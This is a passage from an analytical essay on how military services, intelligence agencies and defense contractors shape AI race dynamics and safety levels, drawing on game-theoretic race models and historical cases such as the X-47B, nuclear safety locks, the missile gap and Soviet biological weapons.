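| **Net value to the service** | **−3** | **+5** |

The service counts the full military benefit and pays the full cost in both cases. It rejects the system that replaces its pilots, although the country would gain from it. Because other people bear half of the harm from accidents, the service buys the system that expands its mission even though the country would lose.

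The service's choice also depends on where the money comes from. If Congress paid for the pilot-replacing system with new funds, the system's value to the service would rise from −3 to +1, and the service would accept it. New funds for the other system would make that bad purchase even more attractive to the service.

### Drones that threatened pilots

In 2013, the US Navy landed an experimental drone, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier. Scharre's *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014) listed it among the most advanced robotic systems in the world and warned that the American lead was fragile. But the Navy never turned the X-47B into a regular program. The political scientist Michael Horowitz considers this a prime example of bureaucratic politics, according to War on the Rocks. Unlike software that sorts surveillance footage, which leaves everyone's job much the same, a drone that could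 fly strike missions from a carrier competes with the Navy's pilots.

The Navy also had a reason to want drones. The think tank CNAS (2015) argued that carriers obviously needed unmanned aircraft to stay relevant against enemies who could keep them at a distance. If so, the Navy's decision not to buy more X-47Bs protected its pilots' role at some risk to its carriers. But the X-47B was only a demonstrator, so that decision proves little by itself. The Navy's next carrier drone, the MQ-25, is more telling because it is a tanker whose main job is to refuel piloted jets.

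The US Army treated its drones in much the same way, according to Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache helicopters. Its commander said this raised mission success rates from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. But when the Army adopted the pairing in its regular units from 2014, it used drones mainly to extend what helicopter pilots could see. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center opposed buying many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

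The Army chose the Shadow, a drone that was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle, so some units left theirs behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end. The culture that had kept drones in a minor role also made it hard for the Army to admit that a drone program had failed.

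### The contest to adopt

Service interests don't explain all slow adoption. Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Even a perfectly unified state would need to develop better sensors, build more drone factories, and train people. Congress also sometimes protects old equipment that a service wants to retire. The Air Force tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk drones, but congressional committees repeatedly stopped it.

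The Pentagon's Replicator program shows how hard it can be to assign blame for a program's shortfall. It began in 2023 and aimed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, and most of those were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. The services had influence over the program because the money came from their existing budgets and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. But Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had given them that influence by deciding against a separate budget line, as she wanted to move quickly without creating new bureaucracy. A shortage of manufacturing capacity also held the program back.

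Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he disputed the idea of a spending race, since AI made up only about 1 percent of the US defense budget. He argued that working out how to use a technology matters more than having it first or having the best version. This is a problem for race models in which the first to build a system wins, because a country could build a system first and still lose its advantage if its army used it only to supplement the old one.

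China has similar problems. A 2019 War on the Rocks article attributed the Chinese military's long attachment to land forces to entrenched interests and corruption among senior officers, and described state-owned arms makers as bureaucracies protecting their own turf. If service politics reduces both countries' capability by 0.1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lead between them stays the same, and so does the predicted safety level. Adding bureaucratic delay to only one country will therefore give a misleading result.

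Reluctance to adopt AI can also be a form of caution. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. It is probably in the country's interest for captains to have that freedom, even if it makes the Navy look slow to adopt AI.

War on the Rocks predicts that bureaucratic politics will matter less in a crisis, when agencies defer to the president, and more when officials divide up money or carry out a policy. Steckler likewise thinks that a total war against an equal opponent would remove most of the barriers. The services would therefore have the most influence in the years when a country chooses its AI systems and writes its testing rules, and less in a crisis, when leaders decide whether to use those systems.

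### Missiles and bombers nobody needed twice

Rivalry between services can also produce too much of a technology. In 1955 the Pentagon approved two missiles with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. Running two projects made sense in case one failed. But in 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson ruled that the Air Force would operate all land-based missiles of that range, and the Army went on developing Jupiter anyway. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Eisenhower administration put both missiles into production. The United States placed Thors in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. Kennedy later secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters from Turkey as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

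The B-70 bomber came closer to a pure prestige program, a project that an organization values for its own status or mission beyond any use to the country. The Air Force wanted the bomber to fly at three times the speed of sound. President Eisenhower doubted that a country with long-range missiles needed it, and in 1961 President Kennedy reduced it to a research project. The next year, the Air Force's allies in the House of Representatives tried to order the administration to spend $491 million on the B-70, but Kennedy talked the committee chairman out of it. The program produced two prototypes and cost about $1.5 billion.

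A single rational state could have made some of these choices. After Sputnik, when Americans feared they were falling behind, paying for two missiles may have seemed better than risking a delay. The B-70 is stronger evidence of a separate service interest, because the Air Force kept asking for production even though two presidents from different parties opposed it. The B-70 case also shows that a determined president can overrule a service.

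Rivalry between services could affect safety directly. Suppose a country's army and navy are each building the same powerful AI system, one leads by 0.1, and each chooses its own safety level. The country doesn't care which finishes first, so its enmity is 0 and the leading service could take every precaution. But if each service has an enmity of 0.5 toward the other, the formula from the first race example gives a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The risk of disaster would then be 80 percent, even with no foreign rival.

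The danger would disappear if the enmity between the two services were 0.1 or less, or if a defense secretary set a minimum safety level and could enforce it. The two services, like rival laboratories, can be treated as one player only if someone above them sets their safety levels.

### Who wants the bomb

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied similar reasoning to whole nuclear programs in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). The usual explanation is that a state builds the bomb because a rival threatens its security. Sagan compared this explanation with two others, one based on domestic politics and one on norms and status.

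In the domestic account, people who would benefit from a weapons program form a coalition. It usually includes staff of the nuclear laboratories, parts of the military, and politicians who expect the bomb to win them votes. They respond to a foreign threat, but they also encourage leaders to take an alarming view of the rival and promise them that a bomb will be affordable.

India is one of Sagan's main cases. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, but India didn't test one until 1974. Sagan argues that a state driven mainly by fear of China would have moved faster. A small circle of scientists and advisers around Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision, and senior defense officials had little part in it. Her government was unpopular at the time, and the test increased her support. The military didn't drive the decision, which shows that officers don't always lead the push for a new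 weapon.

If an AI race began this way, people who wanted the program would have helped create the "enmity" in a race model. A modeler who measured how threatened a government felt and used that to explain its racing would have cause and effect partly backward. India's case is debatable, though, because a state that wants a bomb mainly for security can still take ten years over it for technical and diplomatic reasons.

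### Locks and safer bombs

The history of nuclear safety devices is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a military service chooses the level of safety its country would choose. The always/never problem is that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. A service that trains to fight worries most that the weapon will fail when ordered.

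Suppose a lock would spare the country an expected harm of 5 from accidents and unauthorized use, but the service would lose 2 in money and readiness by installing it. The country would be better off with the lock. But a service that expects to bear only 30 percent of the harm would save itself only 1.5, less than the 2 it would lose, so it refuses to install the lock.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Members of Congress had visited bases there and found the weapons poorly protected. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, didn't want such locks on its own weapons, because a lost code or a faulty switch could stop an attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the command had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman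 missiles to all zeros and left it that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied this.

The Air Force was slow to adopt safer bomb designs. In the early 1970s engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, developed a system to stop fire, lightning or a stray electrical signal from setting off a warhead. In November 1974 Sandia urged the government to add the system to older weapons or retire them. Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control* (2013) that the Air Force was reluctant to spend money on old weapons when it could buy new ones. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at a base in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

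Pressure from outside the Air Force changed its practice. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported on the dangers of a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off those bombers, more than 15 years after Sandia's warning. An expert panel confirmed the safety concerns in a report to Congress that December. In September 1991, as the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush took the bombers themselves off alert.

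The Air Force could reasonably defend accepting some danger in return for readiness, since none of its accidents had caused a nuclear explosion and a national leader who feared a surprise attack might have made the same choice. Several administrations also knew about the problem and let it continue, so the Air Force was not solely to blame. The record is consistent with a service that put readiness first and civilian leaders who overruled it only when someone forced them to address the issue.

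### Accidents that leaders don't hear about

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines how well the US military managed the risk of nuclear accidents. He compared two theories. One holds that organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they have backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts interact in complicated ways and there is little time to respond. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory and added a political reason for pessimism: people who would be blamed for an accident have a reason to hide it.

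He found a series of close calls during the Cuban crisis. On October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba after someone ran a test tape at the wrong moment.

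Safety measures contributed to both incidents, since one began with a sabotage alarm and the other with a test of the warning system. Sagan argues that the military learned less from such events than it should have, because local units had an incentive to report that everything was under control and senior commanders to believe them.

Suppose a force has 20 near-accidents a year, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming a disaster. The yearly risk of a disaster is about 18 percent. If units report only five of the near-accidents, leaders will estimate the risk at about 5 percent. A national leader could then accept a risk that seemed reasonable for winning a race, when the true risk was almost four times as high. This is a principal-agent problem, in which the people acting for a leader know more than the leader does and have different interests.

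### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

One remedy is to have someone outside the services assess their weapons. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for this purpose in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the watchdog that audits the government for Congress, lists its authorized civilian posts before and after the order:

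| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Other counts of the office's size before the cut differ. The Washington Times (2025) reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff, while an August 2026 letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives 126 authorized civilian posts. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilian positions in 2025, though it later regained some.

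The number of weapons programs overseen by the Pentagon's weapons testing office fell from 265 to 173. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. They also worried that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs on that route (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The Pentagon has also stopped publishing the office's reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

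The services stood to gain from weaker outside testing, and Hegseth put a Navy testing official in charge of the office. In their letter, the lawmakers asked whether the services or defense companies helped choose which programs to drop, but no public evidence shows that they did. Hegseth signed the order and said he wanted to save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. The Pentagon acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, took part in the review that led to the order.

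The cut therefore looks like a choice made at the top that happened to suit the services. A unitary-actor model can explain it, since a country that thinks it is in a close race may decide to test less. But the model leaves out that the defense secretary also weakened one of his best ways of finding out what the services are doing. Future safety levels will therefore depend more on the services, regardless of what he wants.

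### Orders for an AI-first military

In a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force and said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy came from the top of the department, and it is close to what a race model would predict from a single player who badly wants to win.

The services still have to carry out the strategy. An order can remove a test or an approval immediately, but new training and tactics take years. Steckler points out that the Army needed 12 years to replace its fitness test. In the short run, such a strategy could therefore lower a country's safety level without adding much to its capability, which no single rational player would choose. Steckler also argues that cutting testing could slow adoption, because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust.

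The offices meant to manage the risk are not growing along with it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. The posts may be empty because senior leaders give the office low priority or because of ordinary trouble with hiring.

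### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth has also tried to bypass the services. In July 2026 he created a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" over drones and robots (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to begin operating. The project's two leaders answer directly to Hegseth (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to their memo, he can delegate authorities he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want.

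This too is a choice made at the top, and it makes most sense if Hegseth believed that the services would not adopt drones quickly enough by themselves. Each service will still set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). One day after Hegseth's speech, the Army ordered a separate command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The Army may have been protecting its own authority or moving in the direction Hegseth wanted, and the timing fits both. Start-up money for Hegseth's command is uncertain because it depends on a bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

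If the command opens, its interests will, by Halperin's argument, soon differ from those of the secretary who created it. Pilots won't dominate it, so it will have little reason to hold drones back. Its officers will depend on autonomous weapons for their careers and budgets, so they will have reason to want more of these weapons than the country needs and to play down their failures. A future defense secretary who wanted to slow down might then face a four-star commander with allies in Congress, much as Kennedy did over the B-70.

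## Intelligence agencies and what leaders know about the race

A defense secretary who wanted to slow down would need to know how close the rival was. Leaders rely on their intelligence agencies for that, and the agencies often have a stake in the answer. Race models leave this step out by specifying what "the state" knows about its rival before it chooses a safety level.

### When knowing more raises the risk

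In the earlier two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, where capabilities ranged from 0 to 0.4, the risk of disaster was highest when each team knew only its own capability. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, the risk would be highest, at 23 percent, when both teams knew both capabilities. It would be 19 percent if each team knew only its own capability, and zero if neither team knew either capability.

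The ranking changes because a weak team that knows only its own capability wins only if its rival is even weaker, whereas public knowledge is dangerous whenever the two teams are closely matched. If capabilities vary widely, the teams are less likely to both be weak than to be closely matched.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. They add a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is, and the leading team wins with probability

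1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead in score)), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718.

With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 88 percent of the time if *m* is 20. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, close rivals gain little from cutting corners, and openness helps by showing some laggards that they are too far behind to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, so openness should do more good then than near the end.

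### Exaggerating the rival

A leader's beliefs can also be wrong. In the first race example, the true lead was 0.3 and enmity was 0.4, so the frontrunner's safety level (the lead divided by enmity) was 0.75. The table shows what happens if an agency overestimates or underestimates the laggard's capability by 0.1 and the laggard knows the truth.

| Lead the frontrunner's leader believes in | Frontrunner's safety level | Winner | Risk of disaster | Frontrunner's payoff |
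|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (laggard exaggerated) | 0.5 | Frontrunner | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.75 | Frontrunner | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.4 (laggard underrated) | 1 | Laggard, at just under 0.7 | 30% | 0.42 |

Overestimating the laggard doubles the risk and gains the frontrunner nothing, because it would have won anyway. But underestimating the laggard is slightly worse for the frontrunner, which then loses the race. So even an agency that cares only about the country has a reason to lean toward high estimates of the laggard, although they are more dangerous for the world.

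A frontrunner could even believe it was 0.3 behind, roughly the mistake the United States made about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. It might then choose a safety level of 0.45, as the laggard did in the original example, and win with a 55 percent risk of disaster.

### What the leader knows

Davis (2021) argues in *War as an Internal Information Problem* that asking what a state knows makes little sense, because its leaders make decisions using information from agencies that may have different goals.

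In Davis's model, a leader makes a demand on a rival country without knowing whether the leader's own army is strong, middling or useless. An intelligence agency knows how strong the army is, but it values victory in war more than the leader does. Suppose a strong army would win with probability 0.6 and a middling one with probability 0.5, and war would do each side damage worth a tenth of what is in dispute. The rival would concede a 0.7 share to a country with a strong army and a 0.6 share to one with a middling army.

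An agency that puts 50 percent more weight on victory would rather fight than accept either deal, so it reports a middling army as strong. It tells the truth about a useless army because it doesn't want a war it is certain to lose. If the leader hears "strong" and thinks the report is 80 percent likely to be true, demanding 0.7 is still the best choice. In the other 20 percent of cases, the rival refuses and the countries fight a war that an honest report would have prevented.

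The leader in this example understands the agency's bias but still can't learn the truth from it. Davis assumes the rival knows the strength of both armies and admits this is implausible, but with this assumption the example shows that the leader's ignorance alone can cause a war. If the agency is unbiased, there is an equilibrium in which it always tells the truth and the countries never fight.

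This model describes a crisis, and the result can be different in a race. Suppose the frontrunner's lead is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, enmity is 0.4, and only the laggard and the frontrunner's intelligence agency know which lead is the true one. With an honest agency, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 or 1, and the average risk of disaster is 25 percent. If the agency always reports a lead of 0.2 and the leader believes it, the risk is 50 percent. A leader who ignores the agency does best to take every precaution, even though the country then loses the race half the time. This lowers the risk to 10 percent and gives the country an expected payoff of 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 it would get with an honest agency.

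An agency that exaggerates how close a rival is does the most damage when the leader trusts it. If the leader doesn't trust it, the agency may do less harm, but it also can't credibly warn the leader when the rival really is close.

### Provoking both sides

A hawkish insider can also influence the rival. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) study an insider, such as a politician or an intelligence agency, who wants their country to act aggressively and knows how its leader is inclined. One of their examples is Pakistan's ISI, whose militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001. Both countries then moved troops to their shared border.

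The insider in the model can only make public statements, and everyone knows what the insider wants. Each of the two leaders chooses a hawkish or a dovish action without knowing how much aggression lowers the other's payoff. Suppose a leader gains 1 by acting hawkishly against a dovish rival and loses 3 by acting dovishly against a hawkish one, and that acting hawkishly always lowers this leader's payoff by 2. This leader prefers to act dovishly if the rival does too, but will act hawkishly if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to.

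The insider makes a provocative statement when the leader at home is a moderate of this kind who would otherwise have stayed peaceful. The statement makes the rival more likely to act hawkishly, and the leader at home does the same out of fear. Silence also makes the rival more likely to act hawkishly, because it suggests that the leader at home isn't one of these moderates. Conflict therefore becomes more likely whether or not the insider speaks, and both leaders would be better off without the insider, even if the leader at home is a hawk.

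This works only if aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other. The RAND game meets that condition because, with the earlier numbers, accelerating leaves a country worse off by 1 if its rival holds back and better off by 2 if its rival accelerates. If aggression made the other side back down, a dovish insider would have influence but a hawkish one would not.

The insider frightens the leader at home by first alarming the rival, so a secret briefing that the rival never hears wouldn't have the same effect. In an AI race, the danger would come from leaks and speeches that reach both governments.

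### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. That November, a US intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. There was little evidence for the number. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces it to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to build about 500 long-range bombers, partly because it thought a Moscow factory was making them in batches of ten. CIA economists studied the bombers' tail numbers and found that the factory was making them in batches of five. After Sputnik, the estimators replaced the 500 bombers in their forecast with 500 missiles.

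By 1960 the agencies disagreed openly among themselves, but not in public. The table gives their estimates of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figures and the later count come from Bird and Bird. The September 1961 figures come from an estimate the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

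| Date of estimate | Agency | For 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961 | Main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
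| **Later count** | | **4** | **91** |

Each service's estimate of the Soviet missile force matched its budget interests. A large Soviet force was an argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would run. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and did better if the threat was small. A CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection concludes that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests.

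The Air Force was also reluctant to share its evidence. The committee that checked such claims had to ask in writing for the Air Force's long list of suspected launch sites. The committee then looked at about 95 locations and could confirm only the Soviet test range. Officers at Strategic Air Command argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, defended the officers in a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He knew some of them and thought most believed what they wrote. The Soviets had tested several missiles in quick succession and then paused. The Air Force took the pause as a sign that they were getting ready to deploy, while the CIA took it as a sign that the program was proceeding at a moderate pace. The Army and Navy saw no sign of deployment and concluded that there probably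 wasn't any. Stoertz said that a bomber officer would naturally assume that a hostile great power would build as many missiles as it could, but he thought the Air Force held its view too long.

Self-interest can't explain the whole error. In August 1960 even the lowest estimate for mid-1961 was more than 12 times the true number, and the highest was four times the lowest. The CIA didn't buy missiles, yet its estimate was almost 40 times the true number. The error the agencies shared was smaller for mid-1963, with the lowest estimate about twice the true number and the highest almost eight times. The agencies had also agreed on the figure of 500 missiles in 1957, when they knew least.

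The most accurate agencies may partly have been lucky. Kaplan writes that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb, because he doubted they could build one. The CIA also had something to gain, since its analysts wanted a role in military estimates, which had belonged to the services. British intelligence is a useful comparison because it had much the same evidence and no stake in the Pentagon's budget. Its ICBM estimates were more accurate than the American ones, but its estimates of shorter-range missiles were poor for most of the period.

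The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* is cautious about the Air Force's motives but points out that the Air Force benefited from the high numbers. Missing evidence probably explains why everyone guessed too high. Self-interest better explains the Air Force's estimate in September 1961. Satellite photographs had persuaded the other agencies to lower theirs, but the Air Force still claimed at least twice as many Soviet missiles as they did.

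### Who believed in the gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a race made dangerous by private information. They write that the United States built missiles quickly because the US Air Force thought the Soviets were far ahead. But Dwight Eisenhower, who was president for most of this period, didn't share the Air Force's view. He had asked an aide to find out why the Soviet bombers predicted earlier had never appeared, and the answer made him doubt the claims about missiles as well.

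Some people outside the intelligence agencies knew less than they thought. After 1958 the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, received estimates only from the Air Force. According to Kaplan, its analysts tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles and thought these numbers were low, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. In 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, told the CIA's director that the director's own staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him, but an investigation found no such tests.

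John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while the evidence remained uncertain, but that he was not ignorant of the intelligence after July 1960. In a recording that opens the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara blames the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy jokes that he helped spread it.

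Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the mistake by boasting about missiles he didn't have. John Prados, a historian on the JFK Library's panel, says that a Soviet spy working for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had access to the American estimates. If so, Khrushchev could find out how far the Americans believed him.

The agencies argued for years without changing one another's minds, until new sources of evidence ended the dispute. Eisenhower had ordered the CIA to develop spy planes and satellites, and in 1961 the satellites covered enough Soviet territory to show that most suspected sites were empty. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported the same year that Khrushchev was bluffing. Looking for evidence was also dangerous. According to the CIA history, the controversy led directly to the U-2 flight that the Soviets shot down in May 1960.

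Better information didn't stop the buildup either. By 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four, yet by 1965 it had produced more than 1,000. The false estimates may have started some of these programs, but they can't explain why the country kept building after September 1961.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

American agencies disagreed about another country during the missile gap, but parts of a government can also be unaware of what its other parts are doing, as happened in the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that the program used closed cities that most maps left out.

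According to the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, only a small circle of party leaders, officers, weapons scientists and security officials knew about the Soviet biological weapons program. Many of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record on the Biological Weapons Convention did not know about the program. After a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, the American and British ambassadors complained to Moscow. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo describing the program. People who have studied it disagree about how much Gorbachev already knew.

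Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to record this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machines without it. His account is secondhand. Local doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients, while officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB took hospital records. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief at the time, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

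A single-actor model can explain the decision to cheat, since Soviet leaders approved the program and hid it from their rivals. It is less useful for predicting safety, because the people who might have demanded precautions didn't know about the program. It is also misleading about how far other states can trust a promise. A diplomat who doesn't know about a secret AI project can sincerely deny that it exists, so the diplomat's sincerity is not evidence that there is no project.

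Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons program President Nixon had ended in 1969. If Garthoff is right, one part of the US government was giving the Soviets a reason to race while the president was trying to stop.

### Official estimates of Chinese AI

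US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment that China had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That June, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. In September, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them worse than leading American models on performance, cost and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek trailed far behind.

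These statements give different impressions but don't strictly contradict one another. A country can have an ambitious strategy, be several months behind and still do badly on a particular set of tests. Officials came closer to contradicting one another about chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg reported that officials had concluded Huawei could make a few million AI chips in 2026.

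The estimates are for different years, and Huawei may have been expanding quickly. But each suited the policy it accompanied. A low estimate suggests export controls are working, and a high one suggests there is little point in withholding American chips. Kessler also warned Congress against a false sense of security, so it would be unfair to treat his figure as simple advocacy. Unlike in the missile gap, the higher estimate of the rival supported selling it technology, so an inflated estimate doesn't always push a country toward racing.

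The intelligence agencies may disagree more than the public can see, because their published threat assessment is a joint one with no dissenting footnotes. In 1960 the agencies did record dissents in footnotes, but these were secret, and senators who heard only the Air Force's numbers thought the administration was deluded.

Outsiders can check some claims about Chinese AI. Several Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and test, whereas no American had seen a Soviet ICBM up close in 1960. But testing a released model doesn't reveal what its developer has held back, how many chips the country has or what its armed forces are doing with them. Leaders still depend on their intelligence agencies to answer those questions, and the agencies' interests can more easily affect the answers.

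## Defense contractors and AI suppliers

Private companies build most of the AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies use. A supplier earns money from orders whether or not its country wins the race, and it suffers only part of the harm from an accident. It can influence what the government buys and how much testing is done beforehand, though it doesn't set national policy.

### What a supplier gains from a race

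In the RAND game's original example, racing carried a catastrophic cost of 3, and an unbiased leader held back as long as the rival did. Suppose racing also brings a supplier extra profit worth 1, and the supplier would bear a tenth of the catastrophic cost, or 0.3. The supplier would then gain 0.7 if its country raced, even if racing did not improve the country's chances of being first. It would gain just as much if both countries raced, although both would be worse off than under mutual restraint.

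A supplier can want a race without wanting to cut corners in it. By the formula used earlier for leaders, a supplier that earns the same whether its country wins or safely loses has a personal enmity of zero toward the foreign rival. It therefore has no reason to take risks to overtake that rival, but it may have a strong reason to take them to beat other suppliers at home.

Suppose two domestic firms are competing. The first to deliver gets work worth 100, the other gets work worth 20, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Their enmity is 0.8, so a firm with a lead of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.375. If the runner-up got work worth 70, enmity would fall to 0.3 and the leading firm could take every precaution. How a government divides its orders can therefore matter as much as its safety rules.

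Suppliers also earn money from projects that fail. In 2021 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), reports that by 2023 the program had cost about $1.5 billion and most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Microsoft did eventually lose its leading role because of the failure, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, took over in 2025.

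### Follow-on contracts

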